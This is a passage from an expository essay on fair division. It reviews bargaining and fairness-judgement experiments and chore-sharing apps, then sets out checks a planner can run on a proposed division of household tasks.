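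The even splits under secrecy fit Nash's solution, but the players may simply have divided equally the only thing they could both see. Roth and Malouf tested this with 46 pairs, mostly second-year business students, who bargained over chips worth money. In some games, each chip for the second player used up two that the first player could have had. These games are the ordinary 100-chip game with the first player's payoffs multiplied by 1.5 and the second player's by 0.75, so Nash's solution changes from 50 chips each to 75 for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth still agreed on close to 50 each. The first player's lead averaged between 2 and 7.3 chips, well below the predicted 37.5.

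When the second player's chips were worth three times as much and both players knew it, the agreements shifted towards equal money. Of the 41 agreements that left no gains unused, 37 lay between equal chips and equal money. So when people didn't have the money figures, they compared chips instead. A and B, who can't compare hours with points, may well compare how many tasks each gets.

Bargainers have a stake in the standard they propose. A player with a small prize gains from equal money, and a player with a large one gains from equal tickets. Their agreements show which arguments work on an opponent, but these may differ from what either player thinks is fair.

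### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, surveyed people who had nothing to gain from the division. Between 1978 and 1980, they added a question to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination, asking applicants how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. The question listed five possible divisions, and each applicant saw one version of it.

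Jones and Smith divide grapefruit and avocados, with Smith receiving whatever Jones does not. In the version about needs, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit. In the version about tastes, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the version about beliefs, the men differ only in how much of the vitamin they think each fruit contains, and nobody knows the true amounts.

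| Jones receives | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the numbers measured needs, most people chose to give Jones eight grapefruit, which gives each man 800 on his own scale. When they measured tastes, the most popular choice was to give Jones all the grapefruit, which makes the total as high as possible.

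The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20. With needs, 82% again equalised the vitamin, which cut Jones's share to 4 grapefruit. With tastes, only 6% chose that division, and 47% gave Jones all 12. People were much more willing to make up for Smith's poor metabolism than for his weak liking of fruit. But when his body could extract only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, the share who equalised the vitamin fell to 38%.

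People can choose differently in two problems about needs even when the parties can reach the same benefits in both. In another version, Smith has no use for grapefruit, and Jones needs one avocado for every two grapefruit to absorb the vitamin. The two men can reach exactly the same pairs of health benefits as before. But only 37% of 110 people chose the division with equal benefits, and 38% chose the one that gives Jones all the grapefruit and each man 6 avocados. The even split of avocados, the one fruit both men can use, probably attracted the people who chose the second division. Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the largest-burden rule all treat the two problems alike because they look only at the benefits or costs that the parties can reach.

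Yaari and Bar-Hillel note that the goods could also be unpleasant duties, but they asked only about fruit or money. If the pattern holds for tasks, it matters why B gave y 50 points. People would probably want to spare B if y hurts its back, and would be less willing if B just finds y dull. B gives y 50 points in both cases, so a planner who sees only the points can't tell which complaint others will take seriously.

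The questions were hypothetical, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that people would divide real fruit the same way. The examination setting may also have prompted applicants to look for a correct answer, but lecture audiences who volunteered answers in a relaxed setting responded much as the applicants did.

### Equal payoffs against envy-freeness

Envy-freeness appeals to theorists because it needs no comparison between people. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, tested whether it also guides people who bargain for real money. Their 204 participants, mostly students in Bonn, divided indivisible goods in pairs or groups of three. Each good or bundle had a different cash value for each player, and in most rounds everyone could see all the values.

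In one round, a pair could choose a division that paid 46 to one player and 47 to the other. The player with 46 would have got 60 from the other's bundle, so this division caused envy. Another division paid 55 and 38 and was envy-free, since neither player would have gained by swapping bundles. Of the 22 pairs that reached an agreement, 21 chose the nearly equal payoffs and one chose the envy-free division.

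Herreiner and Puppe designed six rounds of this kind. In three of them the nearly equal division caused envy, and pairs chose it over its rival 62 times to 4. In the other three it was envy-free, and pairs chose it 66 times to 0. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). Envy-freeness had some influence on the pairs' choices, but far less than equal payoffs did.

Groups of three divided money as well as goods. In one round, they could allocate the goods so that the players valued their own at 45, 40 and 45, and they had 8 units of money to add. Giving the second player five units would bring that player level with the others. Giving the third player five units would remove that player's envy of the first, whose good the third player valued at 50. Half of the 16 groups split the money 1, 6 and 1, which gave every player a payoff of 46, and none used it to remove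 the envy. Across all the three-player rounds, 70% of agreements had the smallest possible gap between the richest and poorest player, while only 31% were envy-free or used the money solely to reduce envy.

Players sometimes give up money to be paid equally. *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009), which reuses some of the same sessions, reports a round where one division paid each player 45 and another paid one player 46 and the other 75. Both players would have earned more under the unequal division, but 22 of 43 pairs chose the equal one.

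In other sessions, the players saw only how each of them ranked the 16 possible bundles. They used the ranks in place of money and looked for a division that gave both players bundles of similar rank, even though the instructions had warned them, with extreme examples, that the payoffs behind two rankings could be very different. They arrived, without being told to, at something close to the scale that Echenique and Núñez proposed for people who know only each other's rankings.

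They were also less wasteful. When both players could do better than the division with the most equal ranks, only 6 of 186 agreements were for that division. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that unequal ranks are easier to accept because they need not mean unequal money. Roth and Malouf's players behaved similarly when each knew only their own prize. In a game where one player could get at most 60% of the tickets and the other at most 30%, 17 of 19 pairs gave both players their maximum, and only one pair gave both 30%.

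The number of items each player received also mattered. In one round, two divisions were equally unequal in rank, and both improved on the most equal division. Fourteen pairs chose the one that gave each player two goods, and three chose the one that split the goods three to one. A's complaint about doing two tasks to B's one is therefore predictable, even though B's task would take A longer than A's own two.

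Herreiner and Puppe warn that payoffs are unusually easy to compare in a laboratory, because everyone's appear side by side on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people know much less about one another's costs. Envy-freeness could then matter more to them, because each person can check it using only their own costs.

### What happens with chores

According to an account from the University of Tokyo, Igarashi and Yokoyama's Kajibuntan app shows people who share chores pie charts of each person's current share. It also proposes a more balanced division, with a weekly breakdown of who does what.

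JST, Japan's science and technology agency, says the app aims to share housework with less burden on everyone involved. Both partners can easily accept a new division that does this. If A does x and B does y and z, swapping saves A 2 hours and B 60 points, and nobody has to compare hours with points. But if a couple's division is already efficient, it can become more equal only if one partner takes on a larger burden, and that partner has to accept the app's way of measuring burdens.

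A chart of housework also leaves out paid work. In Japan, wives still do most of the unpaid work, while husbands spend more hours in paid jobs. A division that looks balanced on the chart can look unequal once paid work is counted, and vice versa. The couple have to agree on which work to count before the percentages are much use to them.

Spliddit was a website that applied fair-division methods to everyday problems. Lin and colleagues, who studied methods that only compare bundles, report that its cases had about three parties on average and ten at most. Groups this small can usually talk, and talking affects what they think is fair. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) cites a 2017 study by Lee and Baykal in which, about a third of the time, participants judged Spliddit's division less fair than one their group had reached by discussion. The paper also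 reports that people thought Spliddit's divisions fairer after getting a chance to change them, alone or with the group.

Another study it cites, from 2018, found that people trust algorithms to be as fair as humans at mechanical jobs, such as processing data, but less fair at jobs that need subjective judgement. Adding up minutes is mechanical, but parties may want to decide for themselves how much worse a disliked chore is than a neutral one, since that takes judgement.

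Keeping to a proposed division is a stronger test of acceptance than liking it on a screen. The most useful evidence would come if researchers followed couples and flatmates for several months as they tried out a proposed division, and recorded whether they blamed the division or each other when it broke down.

### Acceptance is not proof

A planner can learn from these experiments which comparisons people make without prompting and which ones they will accept from an opponent. This is useful when nothing else settles the exchange rate, because the parties then need a convention, and a convention works only if they accept it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel go further and say we should test theories of justice against moral intuitions, much as Rawls proposed, though they allow that a good enough theory may sometimes overrule those intuitions.

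Their question about beliefs shows that a popular comparison can be badly wrong. About half the applicants gave Jones 8 grapefruit, so that each man would get 800 milligrams by his own belief. If Jones is right about the vitamin, he gets 800 and Smith gets 400. If Smith is right, the amounts are reversed. The men expect equal amounts, but their expectations cannot both be correct. Yaari and Bar-Hillel put the same question to 44 economists and economics graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it. More than half chose the same division and gave the equal amounts of vitamin as their reason.

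Defenders of the choice can say that each man will at least feel fairly treated, which may be worth something in a household. But both men can feel fairly treated without being equally well off, so a planner should not treat one as a substitute for the other.

Unanimous agreement wouldn't establish how the parties' costs compare either. Narens and Luce showed that two people can agree on every comparison between them even when no fact makes those comparisons true. People may also accept a division because refusing would leave them worse off. A worker with a bad back who fears losing the job may agree to carry one of two boxes, and a poor party may agree to do all three tasks for $10. Acceptance counts for more when the parties can refuse without much harm.

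### Checks for a finished division

Suppose a planner announces that A does y and z and B does x. The parties, or someone reviewing the decision, should first be able to find out how the planner reached it. They need to know that A answered in hours and B in points, and that the planner converted each party's answers into percentages of that party's total for all three tasks, then used the largest-burden rule to choose. They also need to know that the percentages use "no tasks" as their benchmark, so they ignore any other work A or B already does.

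A reviewer can then change one assumption at a time and apply the rule again. Using percentages makes an hour worth 10 points, and the second and third rows of the table set the rate directly instead.

| Change | A does |
|---|---|
| none | y, z |
| an hour counts as 5 points | y, z |
| an hour counts as 15 points | y |
| A has already worked 3 hours today, and these count | y |
| x would take A 3½ hours, not 6 | y |
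| the list includes a fourth task that would take A 90 hours and cost B 1 point | x, y, z |

Halving the value of A's hours leaves the division unchanged, but raising it by half does not. The division also depends on the benchmark, since any earlier work by A of more than one hour moves z to B. It changes too if x would really take A less than 4 hours (fifth row). Because A doesn't do x, its estimate for x is the one that experience is least likely to correct.

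A change in the table is a reason to reject the division only if the change is plausible, and the parties are often the best people to ask. For example, the fourth row probably should matter if only A worked a full day before starting on the chores, but it may not if both did. When a plausible change does alter the result, the planner should say which assumption the result depends on, so that the parties argue about that assumption and not about the arithmetic.

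Each party should also be able to check its own fair share without trusting anyone else's figures. A can check that its tasks, y and z, take 4 of its 10 hours, which is less than half the total and less than the 6 hours B's task, x, would take it. B can check that x costs it 20 of its 100 points, which is less than half the total and less than the 80 points A's tasks would cost it. These figures do not depend on the exchange rate between hours and points, but they do depend on honest estimates. If x would actually take A only 3½ hours, then y and z are more than half of A's total, and A would rather swap.

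When a division meets only a relaxed guarantee, the affected party should see how far its share exceeds its half. For example, if A did only z, B would bear 70 of its 100 points, and would be within its half only after dropping one of its two tasks. B should be told that its share is "20 points over your half", because "fair up to one task" doesn't show the size of the excess.

A planner can also ask what the parties did not see and who gained from that. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, keeping the prizes secret helped the player with the larger prize. In Herreiner and Puppe's experiment, visible payoffs led half the pairs to turn down a division that would have paid both of them more. The planner has to decide what to show, and neither showing everything nor hiding everything is neutral.

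Finally, the parties need a chance to object and propose changes. If A still complains about doing two tasks, the planner can point out that y and z together take A 4 hours, while x would take 6. If A knows this and still prefers x, A's stated costs are incomplete. Perhaps y and z fall at opposite ends of the day, so the cost of doing both is higher than the sum of their separate costs. The planner should then ask A for the cost of the whole bundle and run the division again.
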